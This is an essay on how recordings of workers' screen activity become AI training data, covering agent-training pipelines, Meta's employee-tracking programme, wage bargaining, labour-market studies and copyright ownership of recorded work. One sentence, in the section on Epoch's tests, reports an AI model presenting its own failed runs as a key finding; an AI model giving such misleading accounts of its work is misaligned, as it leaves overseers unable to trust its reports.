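# Workers' Workflow Data as Labour, Property or Trade Secret

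## How recorded work becomes training data for AI

Workflow data are recordings of how people do their jobs: the emails, documents and calls they produce, and the keystrokes, clicks and screens captured as they work. Employers have long kept such records for security and supervision. They now use them to train AI agents, which are software that operates a computer and carries out tasks with little human help, and some also sell them to AI developers. Several bodies of law apply to these recordings and are not consistent with one another. US copyright law treats most of what employees write on the job as the employer's. Trade secret law protects information that a firm takes care to keep secret. Wage, privacy and labour law each govern part of the same recording.

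The discussion below uses an invented case. A claims handler at an insurance company decides what the company pays when a pipe bursts or a roof blows off. The company records her work for a year, trains an AI agent on the recordings, and sells a copy of them to an AI developer. She then wants to join a rival insurer.

### The kinds of workflow data

Workflow data includes both work product, which is whatever a worker makes on the job, and behavioural traces, which are records of how the worker makes it. If an insurance adjuster writes to a policyholder and offers $6,400 for a ruined kitchen, the letter is work product. The behavioural trace records that she opened the plumber's invoice before the photographs, looked up the address, typed 7,100, deleted it and typed 6,400.

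Her tacit knowledge is know-how she uses but has not written down and may be unable to state, such as a sense that the plumber's invoice is too tidy. Her general skill and knowledge is the ability and experience she gains on the job and may lawfully use for a new employer, such as knowing how to read a policy or calm an angry caller. A lot of know-how is both, since "tacit" describes whether anyone has put the knowledge into words and "general" is a legal judgement about who may use it.

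*ShowTellArena* (2026), a test of how well AI agents understand office tasks that people have shown them, starts with the example of a new colleague learning the job. Someone opens the relevant records, points to a value, explains why it matters and says when the usual rule doesn't apply. Much of this knowledge is not fully written down, so it used to leave with the worker. If an employer can record the work and train AI on the recording, the employer keeps some of that knowledge, which gives people a reason to care who owns files they would otherwise never have thought about.

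### From recording to working agent

The process begins with recording people as they work on a computer. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) publishes its method for doing this in unusual detail. Its recorder runs in the background on a person's own computer and saves video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is a structured list of the buttons and fields on display. The project used it to collect 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, from recruited annotators who had all signed consent forms. *CUA-Suite* (2026) contains about 55 hours of continuous video of experts at work in 87 professional applications. An employer could easily collect more, since recording 3,300 people at their desks would produce 55 hours of screen video every minute.

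Raw signals are too dense to train on, since one task can involve thousands of tiny mouse movements and key presses. Software therefore merges them into a short list of meaningful actions (a click, a drag, a typed phrase) and pairs each action with a picture of the screen just before it. The pairing is fiddly. At the instant of a click the cursor already sits on the right button, so a model trained on that picture could simply learn to click wherever the cursor is. Wang and colleagues go back to the moment before the mouse began to move. They end up with an instruction *I* followed by alternating screen states *s* and actions *a*, and the model learns to estimate

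P(a_i | I, s_0, a_0, …, s_i),

the probability of each possible next action given the instruction and everything that has happened so far.

Filtering removes bad examples. The reviewers in *Work2Skill* (2026), a system that turns recordings into written instructions for agents, discarded any demonstration that skipped a key operation or ended in the wrong state. Wang and colleagues kept recordings with mistakes, because an agent trained only on perfect work does not learn to recover from a mistake. They had an AI model mark the wrong steps. Training skips those steps, and the notes on what went wrong help the agent notice its own errors later.

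An agent trained by imitation picks up the habits of whoever it imitates, so an employer also has reason to record its best people. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes a leaked recording in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees are on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. An insurer could select even more narrowly, because it knows which claims handlers' settlements customers accepted and which ended in court, and could train only on the best tenth of its handlers. Those handlers would supply the most useful recordings and so help train the agent most able to compete with them.

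Fine-tuning is one of two ways to train a model on recorded work. Engineers adjust the model's numerical weights until its predictions match the recorded actions. When Wang and colleagues trained an agent on actions alone, it completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. They then had another AI model write out a line of reasoning for every recorded step, and trained on that as well. Their largest model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test. The two scores come from different models and test versions, so the gap does not measure the effect of the reasoning alone, but the team's separate experiments found that it was an important driver of the gains. The AI model reconstructed this reasoning after the fact, and nobody had asked the annotators for their own reasons.

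The other way is to give the model written instructions without changing its weights. In *Work2Skill*, an agent looks through a recording, rechecks the unclear parts, and writes a "skill", a text file with the workflow's rules, the order of the steps and the checks that show the job is finished. Another agent then works from the file without seeing the recording. Across four models, such files raised average scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points on one set of office tasks and by 3.11 to 7.50 on another. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell tools of this kind, and the Chinese "colleague.skill" files, discussed under trade secrets, are another example.

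The two routes produce very different objects from a legal standpoint. Fine-tuning spreads the claims handler's contribution across a model's weights, where it is hard to find or remove. A skill file is a readable document that the insurer can copy, sell or delete, and that could be traced back to her. Deleting the recording does not undo the training in either case.

The agent must then be tested, and a recording is not enough for this. An agent may reproduce the clicks but miss the rule, or remember the rule but miss an exception, so *ShowTellArena* follows each of its 50 demonstrations with a comprehension quiz. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on older business software, similarly uses the recording to specify how a person attempted the task and a separate definition to specify the correct end state. For insurance claims, an experienced claims handler will probably have to supply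 that definition.

Deployment can be quick. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system in which a user demonstrates a task once, corrects the machine's description of the steps, and attaches the saved workflow to later runs, which the agent carries out alone. Deployment also restarts the cycle, because the claims handler creates another training example each time she overrules the agent.

The insurer's thousands of finished letters can teach a model what a good answer looks like, but a developer would also want keystroke logs because they can teach it how to get there: which of the company's systems to open and in what order, what to check before sending, and which figure to reject. *Work2Skill* gives the example of an agent told to "submit my reimbursement", which doesn't specify which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach or what to verify first. Screen video alone provides only some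 of this information. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), which mines online software tutorials, notes that the videos show the cursor and typed text without recording either as data, so another model has to reconstruct both. *LegacyWorld* lists what video may miss altogether, including keyboard shortcuts and typing off screen.

The log does not record why workers act as they do. It shows that the claims handler deleted 7,100 and typed 6,400, but not whether she was applying a clause in the policy, was bothered by the invoice, or mistyped. A behavioural trace shows only part of her tacit knowledge, and a developer who wants the rest must infer it from many cases or get her to explain.

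### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began recording its own office staff to train AI. According to *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Allwork.Space, the Model Capability Initiative captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' computers, with occasional screenshots for context. Neowin reported that it ran on a list of approved applications, including Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VSCode. The stated purpose was to improve Meta's models at tasks they still struggled with, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. In a memo from the previous day, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a broader aim. He envisaged a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them,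 and a "closed loop" in which agents learn from each human intervention.

A Meta spokesman said that the company would use the data only to train models, never to assess performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content, but he did not specify which content. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* published an exchange in which Bosworth told one employee, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." When another employee worried about Gmail, he suggested not checking personal email at work. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

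The programme did not run in Europe, which Platformer attributed to privacy law and worker protections. In heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, law professor Valerio De Stefano said that such logging might breach EU data protection law, that Italy forbids it outright, and that Germany allows keystroke recording only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. Ifeoma Ajunwa, also a law professor, said in the same article that no US federal law limits the surveillance of workers, though some states require employers to give notice.

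Meta employees left flyers in meeting rooms and on vending machines that asked "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" Engadget's *Meta employees are protesting the company's mouse tracking program* reported that both the flyers and a petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects workers who organise. In early June Meta added a 30-minute pause button and a way for some staff to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026).

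Later that month a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recordings. WIRED saw a security notice that listed 45,000 tables of employee data, including private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication of improper access by employees, and Bosworth admitted that the programme had fallen short of its own privacy review. Although Meta had restricted how it would use the data, a screen recorder captures whatever is on the screen, including performance data, so the promise about performance assessments looks weak.

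Meta then suspended the programme and has not publicly restarted it. By September, more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said the programme was suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. It did not say whether the recordings had trained any model. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a timeline dated 28 October, lists no later change. TechSpot reported that Meta also dropped a plan for further layoffs, which would have cut some teams by as much as 60%, after its wider AI overhaul met employee resistance and technical problems.

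### Five questions for any regime

The dispute at Meta was mostly about recording. The claims handler's case involves more than recording, and any legal regime for workflow data has to settle five questions about it.

1. Who may record? The insurer owns the laptop, but the customer on the phone and the handler herself both end up in the file.
2. Who may train? Permission to keep a call for quality control need not include permission to build her replacement from it.
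3. Who may sell? AI companies want to buy firms' old files and emails, Spirit Airlines' records being one case, and EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* notes a flight attendants' union's objections to the trade.
4. Who is paid? Her salary may already cover the recordings, or she may be owed something more for a use that outlasts her job.
5. What may she take to a new job? Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions that OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to upload real work from earlier jobs, with the confidential parts removed. Whether the claims handler could lawfully do that is a different matter from whether she may carry her judgement to a rival.

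A legal regime can set different rules for recording work, training AI on the recordings, and selling them. For example, it might let an employer do the first two but not the third.

### Property, liability and inalienability rules

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave lawyers the standard vocabulary for such answers in a 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article. They argued that when people fight over something, the law decides first who holds the entitlement and then how strongly to protect it.

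Under a property rule, nobody may use the thing without the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. If the claims handler held the right to train on her recordings, the insurer would need to reach a deal with her before using them. If the insurer held the right, she would have to buy the recordings back. Under a liability rule, others may use the thing without consent but must pay a sum that a court or statute sets. The insurer could then train on her work but would owe her, for example, a fixed fee per recorded hour. An inalienability rule forbids the sale even when the holder is willing, so the claims handler could not sign away the right in her employment contract.

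Calabresi and Melamed use an invented tract of land, Guidacres, to show the problem with giving everyone a property rule. The tract is divided among 1,000 owners who each value their parcel at $8,000, and the 100,000 people of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn it into a park. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million, so the sale should go ahead, but it may well collapse because each owner does best by holding out for a larger share of the surplus. A liability rule would let the town take the land at a price set by a court and build the park, but if the court guesses too low, the town pays less than the land is worth to the people who live on it.

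An insurer with 1,000 claims handlers may be able to train an AI agent without recorded work from all of them, whereas a town building a park needs every parcel of land. A property rule may therefore be worth much less to a claims handler than to a landowner, because the insurer can do without one handler who refuses.

One asset can be covered by all three rules at once. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects a man's house against a neighbour who wants to buy it, a liability rule applies if the government takes it for public use, and an inalienability rule voids the sale if he was drunk when he made it. Meta's programme can be classified in the same way. In April the company acted as the holder of the entitlement and did not ask employees for permission. An optional programme would be closer to a property rule in the employees' favour, except that Meta would be granting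 the choice as company policy and could withdraw it. If Italy's ban applies even to a worker who would agree to the logging, it is an inalienability rule.

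## What it means for a worker to stay economically relevant

"Staying economically relevant" can mean having an income or bargaining power, doing work that adds value, or having a way to learn a trade. The best rule for workflow data depends on which of these it is meant to protect. For example, a right to refuse recording might help an insurer's claims handler, but it would do nothing for a trainee whom the insurer decides not to hire.

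### How the four meanings come apart

Suppose the insurer replaces the claims handler with the agent and pays her a royalty on every claim the agent settles. She has an income but no work, and the royalty may stop once the insurer retrains the agent on other people's recordings.

Useful work does not guarantee bargaining power. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that expertise pays well only if a valuable activity requires it and few people have it. The paper compares school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of classroom training and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

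A worker can also have bargaining power while adding little. If a state required a licensed handler to sign every settlement, the insurer couldn't pay a claim without her signature, even if the agent did all the analysis.

Learning a trade is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the people who lose that chance are not yet in the job. Trainees tend to start on small, simple claims, which are probably the first an agent can settle. If the insurer stops hiring trainees, its experienced handlers may earn more, since they are the only people left who can deal with a disputed fire claim. The insurer may not notice that it has trained no one to replace them until they retire.

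Payment for recordings would give workers income, and a veto over using the recordings for training would give them bargaining power, but neither would require the insurer to take on trainees.

### The wage bargain when the firm has an AI agent

A standard bargaining formula shows how an AI agent can cut someone's pay without doing any of her work. Let *y* be the value of what the claims handler produces, and *a* what the insurer gets from AI without her, after paying for the AI. Her outside option, *o*, is what she gets if the two sides reach no agreement, such as the wage at another insurer. If they do agree, they have *y* to divide. If they don't, she gets *o* and the insurer gets *a*. The surplus from agreeing is therefore y − a − o, and if her share of it is *g*, her wage is

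w = o + g(y − a − o).

If y = 10 and o = 6, in thousands of dollars a month, and g = 0.5, then with no useful AI (a = 0) the surplus is 4 and she earns 6 + 2 = 8. If the insurer trains an agent that would bring in 3 without her (a = 3), the surplus shrinks to 1 and her wage falls to 6.5, although she does the same work and the agent may not have settled a single claim. The insurer's gain, y − w, rises from 2 to 3.5. At a = 4 she earns only her outside option of 6. Above that, no wage is both good enough for her and better for the insurer than using the agent alone.

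The same formula can be written as w = (1 − g)o + g(y − a). For a given outside option, her pay therefore holds up only if her output rises as fast as the agent's. If new tools lift *y* to 13 while *a* rises to 3, she earns 8 again.

Selling the recordings can also hurt her by lowering *o*. If the AI developer trains an agent on them and rents it to every insurer in the state, rivals will offer her less. With *a* = 3 and *o* down from 6 to 4, she earns 5.5. But her job is safer than before, because the surplus from keeping her has grown from 1 to 3.

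A veto over training is worth more to her the further her refusal lowers *a*. If the insurer cannot build a useful agent without her recordings, refusing keeps *a* at 0 and is worth 1.5 a month to her. If her colleagues' recordings and a general-purpose model would raise *a* to 2.8 anyway, refusing is worth 0.1. Cullen, Li and Li, whose economic model comes later, study how one worker's sale of data weakens her colleagues in this way.

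The formula takes *g* as given, though unions, employment law and custom all affect it. It also describes someone who already has a job offer, so it does not cover trainees.

### Evidence from customer support

The best-known study of recorded expertise at work is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,172 human customer-support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from earlier customer conversations which replies tended to solve problems, and it suggested replies to the agents during live chats.

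With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by roughly 30% and did better work, while the best and most experienced got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. New agents took about two months to reach a level that had previously taken more than six. This is probably because the assistant passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else.

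Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement during its outages. They had apparently learned something from it and weren't just copying its suggestions, which is good news for learning a trade.

The result is less encouraging for the top agents, whose conversations helped train the assistant but who gained the least from it. In the formula, their *y* barely changed, while the firm's alternative to keeping them improved because it could now hire a novice and supply the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether such workers should be paid for their data. They did not measure wages or hiring, so the study doesn't show whether the top agents lost bargaining power.

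### Early-career hiring

In the 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

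Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found a similar pattern in data on 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. After firms adopted generative AI, junior employment fell relative to other firms, mostly because they hired fewer juniors rather than because they fired more.

Other economists doubt that AI was responsible. Hiring of software developers began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as interest rates rose and technology firms reversed their pandemic expansion. Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of US occupations was not changing much faster than in earlier periods of technological change. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official earnings records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours.

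Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes shocks that hit the whole firm equally but not those that fall mainly on juniors in exposed jobs, such as a hiring freeze at a software company. The Danish result mostly concerns people who already had jobs, so it contradicts their finding less than it appears to. I put more weight on the fall in junior hiring than on any estimate of how much of it AI caused. All four studies use data from before the agents of 2026, so their small or disputed effects are a poor guide to future effects.

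The payroll study's proposed explanation is that AI replaces knowledge from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate has, more easily than tacit knowledge gained through experience. If so, older workers are safe partly because nobody has written down what they know, and recording their work weakens that protection.

### Why new tasks help workers most

Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that which of a worker's tasks are automated matters more than how many. They compare two US clerical jobs over about four decades. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic and left accounting clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Handheld scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, the hard part of an inventory clerk's job, and left counting and stocking. Far more people could do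 the remaining work, so employment grew by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

In an insurance claims office, the effect of an AI agent on workers depends on which tasks it takes over. If it handles routine claims such as burst pipes, the remaining handlers become more specialised and probably better paid, though fewer people can enter the job. If it makes the difficult judgements and leaves people to calm angry callers, there may be plenty of jobs at lower wages. An insurer that trains its agent on the work of its best handlers is trying to automate the difficult judgements.

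Acemoglu and colleagues sort technological change into five kinds. The table gives their examples beside equivalents from a claims office.

| Kind of change | Their example | In a claims office | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Software that formats settlement letters | Up or down |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | A faster version of that software | Up or down |
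| Automation | A robot that installs cable | An agent that settles water claims alone | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | A device that lets a technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory | An assistant that lets a trainee settle a complex claim | Up for the trainee, possibly down for the veteran |
| New task creation | Fibre optics and Ethernet, which need new skills to install | Assessing damage from a new kind of home battery | Up |

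Better tools, whether they augment labour or capital, let each worker produce more, but wages fall if the price of the product falls faster than output rises. Automation usually lowers costs for customers and makes the displaced expertise worth less. Expertise-levelling helps new entrants but harms people who already have the skill, as the support agents' assistant may have done. New tasks require knowledge that few people have yet, so they raise demand for human expertise without devaluing anyone's existing skill. This is why the paper calls only new task creation "unambiguously pro-worker".

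More than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that new tasks are the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income towards zero.

New work does not necessarily go to the people who lost the old work, though. Automation after 1980 displaced mainly production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. Some new work also requires little expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, where pay was low because the required skills were already common or easy to acquire. In the paper's clearest hypothetical case, a tool helps aircraft mechanics move into spacecraft maintenance without harming incumbents, but only on the assumption that there are almost none. Even by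 the paper's own account, such tools may be rare.

A further difficulty is that AI might learn the new tasks too. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that an automation tool must be nearly flawless, whereas a tool that assists an expert can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. This argument is good only while agents still make many mistakes. Recording also shortens the time a new skill stays scarce. If the claims handler is the first person in the company to understand battery fires, and her work is recorded as she learns, the insurer can begin training an agent on her second case. Intellectual property protection for worker expertise, one of the paper's nine policy directions, would slow this process.

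### How much AI developers need workers' data

Before modern AI, programmers could automate only what someone could state as explicit rules. Autor and Thompson use the example of riding a bicycle, which people learn by trial and error without being able to explain the physics. Modern AI can learn from examples, so recordings of skilled work are useful even when the worker cannot explain what she is doing. Developers may not need such recordings, however, because they have other ways to improve their models.

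Reinforcement learning is probably the most important alternative. The model attempts a task many times, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. An insurer could build a mock claims system, fill it with invented policyholders, and reward an agent for reaching the correct payment, all without recording anyone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage of training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. His figures suggest how much it can add. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive Sonnet models had almost identical pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. They still scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

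Somebody still has to build the practice tasks and decide what counts as success. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, reports that Anthropic has thousands of such training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A proof or a piece of code is often easy to check, but a claims settlement may look fine for six months and then end in court. What counts as a good settlement also depends partly on how much risk the insurer will accept. Reinforcement learning therefore reduces the need for recordings of the claims handler's clicks, but may increase the need for her judgement of the results.

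Synthetic data, meaning examples that an AI model writes, is another substitute. Developers already mix it with recordings. Wang and colleagues, for example, added model-written reasoning to each recorded step. A model could also invent a million burst-pipe claims for training, but none would show that one plumber in the insurer's region pads his invoices unless someone had supplied that fact.

Developers have also become more efficient. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. Better data can be a large part of such progress, so greater efficiency does not necessarily mean that clever methods are replacing data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to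 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The tests used fairly easy benchmarks, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also studied web text, so their result is evidence for the value of good data in general but only weak evidence for the value of office recordings.

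Data shortages can also be temporary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a lack of high-quality data limited the company for a time and that computing power is now the main constraint, according to the Chinese financial news item *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次* from 华尔街见闻.

The gaps that general training still leaves are easier to see inside a single organisation. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its staff's regular tasks and graded the work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of those standards on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at judgement and at picking up patterns from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's house style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. GPT-6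 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding.

In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's general capability index.

These results fit the view that tacit knowledge specific to a firm is the hard part. The chart example is especially relevant because the model had the finished charts and still missed what made them good. A recording of the designer at work, including the labels she tried and deleted, might have helped, but Epoch did not test this by comparing a model trained on such recordings with one that wasn't. Models may also overcome this weakness without them. Hong and colleagues dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable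 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

My best guess is that developers will need recordings most for knowledge of a particular firm, such as its customers, exceptions and unwritten standards, and least for general skill, such as reading a policy or using a spreadsheet. The insurer may badly want what the claims handler knows about its customers, but that knowledge does little to improve the offers she could get elsewhere, because a rival has different customers. A rival would pay for her general skill, but developers can most easily get that from other sources.

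Her leverage may outlast a single recording of her work, because insurers change their policies and fraudsters change their methods. An agent trained on last year's claims will need correcting, and she can bargain over each year's corrections. But if agents learn to adapt from a few examples or from the results of their own decisions, the insurer will need less from her each year, and any leverage based on data will fade.

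### If firms and governments stop needing workers

Two essays from 2025 consider what happens if people in general lose this leverage. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate or listen to its citizens than one funded by taxing their work. Drago and Laine argue that companies and states that earn their money from AI will have similarly weak reasons to invest in people. They expect firms to automate junior jobs, in which people learn a trade, before senior ones.

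*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond work. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, people lose influence even if no AI seizes power. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to defend in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying against the rules that protect workers.

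Both arguments explain why an income may not be enough. A displaced claims handler could live comfortably on a government payment or a data royalty, but she would depend on people who no longer need anything from her. Autor and Thompson worry that an end to labour scarcity would threaten democratic stability as well as incomes.

The oil comparison also suggests a reply, because Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and its citizens have shared in the proceeds. Voters can tax companies that don't need their labour, as long as elections still work. Weak institutions may therefore be a bigger danger than the loss of economic leverage, although *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that losing leverage tends to weaken institutions.

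If leverage from data is temporary, workers should use it to get something that lasts. A pension or a share in the company's profits can continue after the recording stops, unlike a fee per recorded hour. In 1960, the US West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for an employer-financed fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The union negotiated this deal while the shipping companies still needed its members to unload the ships.

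## Recorded work as the employer's property

Unlike the dockworkers, a claims handler who wants to bargain over existing recordings has little to withhold, because the insurer that employs her already controls them. The insurer owns the copyright in her letters and reports from the moment she writes them. Copyright mostly does not cover her keystrokes and clicks. The insurer controls those because it holds the files, which is a less secure basis than copyright.

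### Work made for hire in the United States

Under section 201(b) of the US Copyright Act, the employer "is considered the author" of a work made for hire and owns all the rights in it, unless both sides have agreed otherwise in a signed document. Works made for hire include anything an employee prepares within the scope of her job. They also include commissioned work, but only if it falls into one of nine categories, such as a translation, a test, an atlas or part of a film, and both sides sign a document calling it a work made for hire.

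The insurer is in a stronger position than a buyer, because the claims handler never holds the copyright in her letters. The insurer never has to ask her for it or agree a price.

The Act does not define "employee", but the Supreme Court set out a test in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A Washington charity had commissioned a sculpture of a homeless family from James Earl Reid, and both sides claimed the copyright. The Court asked whether the charity had the right to control how Reid worked. It considered the skill involved, who supplied the tools, where and for how long he worked, who set his hours, how the charity paid him, whether it could give him further projects, and whether it provided benefits and paid payroll taxes. No single factor is decisive. Reid had used his own tools in his own studio for less than two months, without benefits, so the Court held that he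 was a contractor and the sculpture was not a work made for hire.

When a court decides whether a worker is an employee or a contractor, tax treatment can outweigh considerable supervision. In *Aymes v. Bonelli* (1992), a programmer had written software for a chain of swimming-pool shops, mostly at the company's office. A federal appeals court held that he was a contractor, as the company had given him no benefits and withheld no payroll tax. An insurer that treats its claims handlers as freelancers to save money risks the same ruling.

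If the worker is an employee, courts then decide whether the work fell within the scope of her employment. They consider whether the employer hired her to do this kind of work, whether she did it mostly in working hours and at the workplace, and whether she did it at least partly to serve the employer. Settlement letters easily meet these criteria, but a program she writes at home for fun to predict which roofs will blow off might not. In the 1990s case *Avtec Systems v. Peiffer*, an employee kept the copyright in a satellite-orbit simulator he had written as a hobby.

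Contractors, unlike employees, own what they write until they sign it away. Insurers often hire independent adjusters after a hurricane, and need a signed assignment to own the adjusters' reports. Without one, a court will usually infer a licence to use a report to settle the claim, but it would be much less likely to extend that licence to selling the report to an AI developer.

### Ownership in the UK and the EU

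British law reaches much the same result, but it treats the employee as the author. Section 11 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes the employer the first owner of the copyright in what she writes in the course of her job, unless they agree otherwise.

*Bridging the Workers' Data Value Gap in the Age of Corporate Automation* (Rättzén, 2025) explains that EU countries differ on who owns the copyright in employees' work. In Germany, the employee keeps the copyright and gives the employer the rights of use that the job requires. Employees in France, Belgium and Sweden also own the copyright by default, though they can assign it. In Spain, the Netherlands, Poland and Hungary, the employer owns it by default. For software, however, an EU directive gives employers the exclusive economic rights in programs their employees write, unless the contract provides otherwise.

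Where a contract does not list the permitted uses of an employee's work, German law limits them to what the contract's purpose requires. An insurer needs its claims handlers' letters to settle claims, but a handler could argue that training an AI agent on them is a different purpose.

Rättzén argues that these defaults matter little in practice because assignment clauses are standard in both employment and contractor agreements. When a clause is missing, a court may still infer one, as a British court did in a 2003 case about the Dr Martens logo. A freelance designer had combined two existing logos for a client without any agreement on copyright, and later sold his supposed rights to a rival shoemaker. The court held that the client was entitled to the copyright because both sides must have expected the client to own its own logo.

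Copyright is also national. According to Rättzén, an employee who writes a report in the US acquires separate copyrights abroad, even though US law gives the American copyright to her employer. An insurer that wants to sell records to a developer in Stockholm therefore needs a clause that assigns it the employees' rights worldwide. Even then, authors can sometimes claim extra pay in the EU if their work earns far more than expected.

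### Why nobody owns a click path

Copyright protects original expression but not facts, which anyone may use. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone directory's alphabetical list of names and numbers was not original enough to protect. A log entry showing that the claims handler opened the plumber's invoice at 10:42 likewise records a fact. Neither she nor the company that made the recording software composed the entry.

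Most recordings mix such facts with copyright material. A keystroke log contains the text of her letter, which the insurer owns. A screen video also copies another company's software interface and the photographs a policyholder took of his kitchen. A recorded call includes the words of a customer, who is not the insurer's employee and has not assigned it any rights.

European law gives an additional right over a database to whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. But in a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the European Court of Justice held that money spent creating the data does not count towards that investment. An insurer could argue that its recorder collects facts about work that was happening anyway, and an opponent could reply that the recorder creates the data. A European employer therefore cannot be sure of having this right.

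The employer's control over behavioural traces therefore rests mainly on possession, device policies and contract. The insurer keeps the logs on its own servers and can refuse anyone access. It typically warns staff in its device policy that it monitors their laptops and treats everything on them as company property. This warning makes it harder for the handler to complain about monitoring, but a company policy cannot create a copyright. Rättzén notes that the employment contract can give the employer commercial control over any work product, whether or not copyright protects it, though courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. Trade secret law may add protection if the insurer keeps the logs confidential.

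None of this makes the handler the owner. If she copied her own click log before leaving, copyright would probably not stop her, but her contract might. In *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026), Washington state legislator Mary Fosse says state law lets employers treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs." Her bill would restrict such sales.

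### What happens when the data leave the employer

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission or a legal excuse, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had sold telephone listings on a disc with a licence that restricted commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the disc and put the listings online. The appeals court held him to the licence even though the listings had no copyright. Judge Frank Easterbrook observed, however, that the licence would not bind somebody who found the disc in the street.

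The insurer faces this problem when it sells click logs. It can forbid the AI developer to pass them on, and sue the developer if it does. It has a much weaker claim against a company that received the logs from the developer and never signed anything, unless trade secret or computer misuse law helps. The insurer therefore has good reason to demand the full price at the start.

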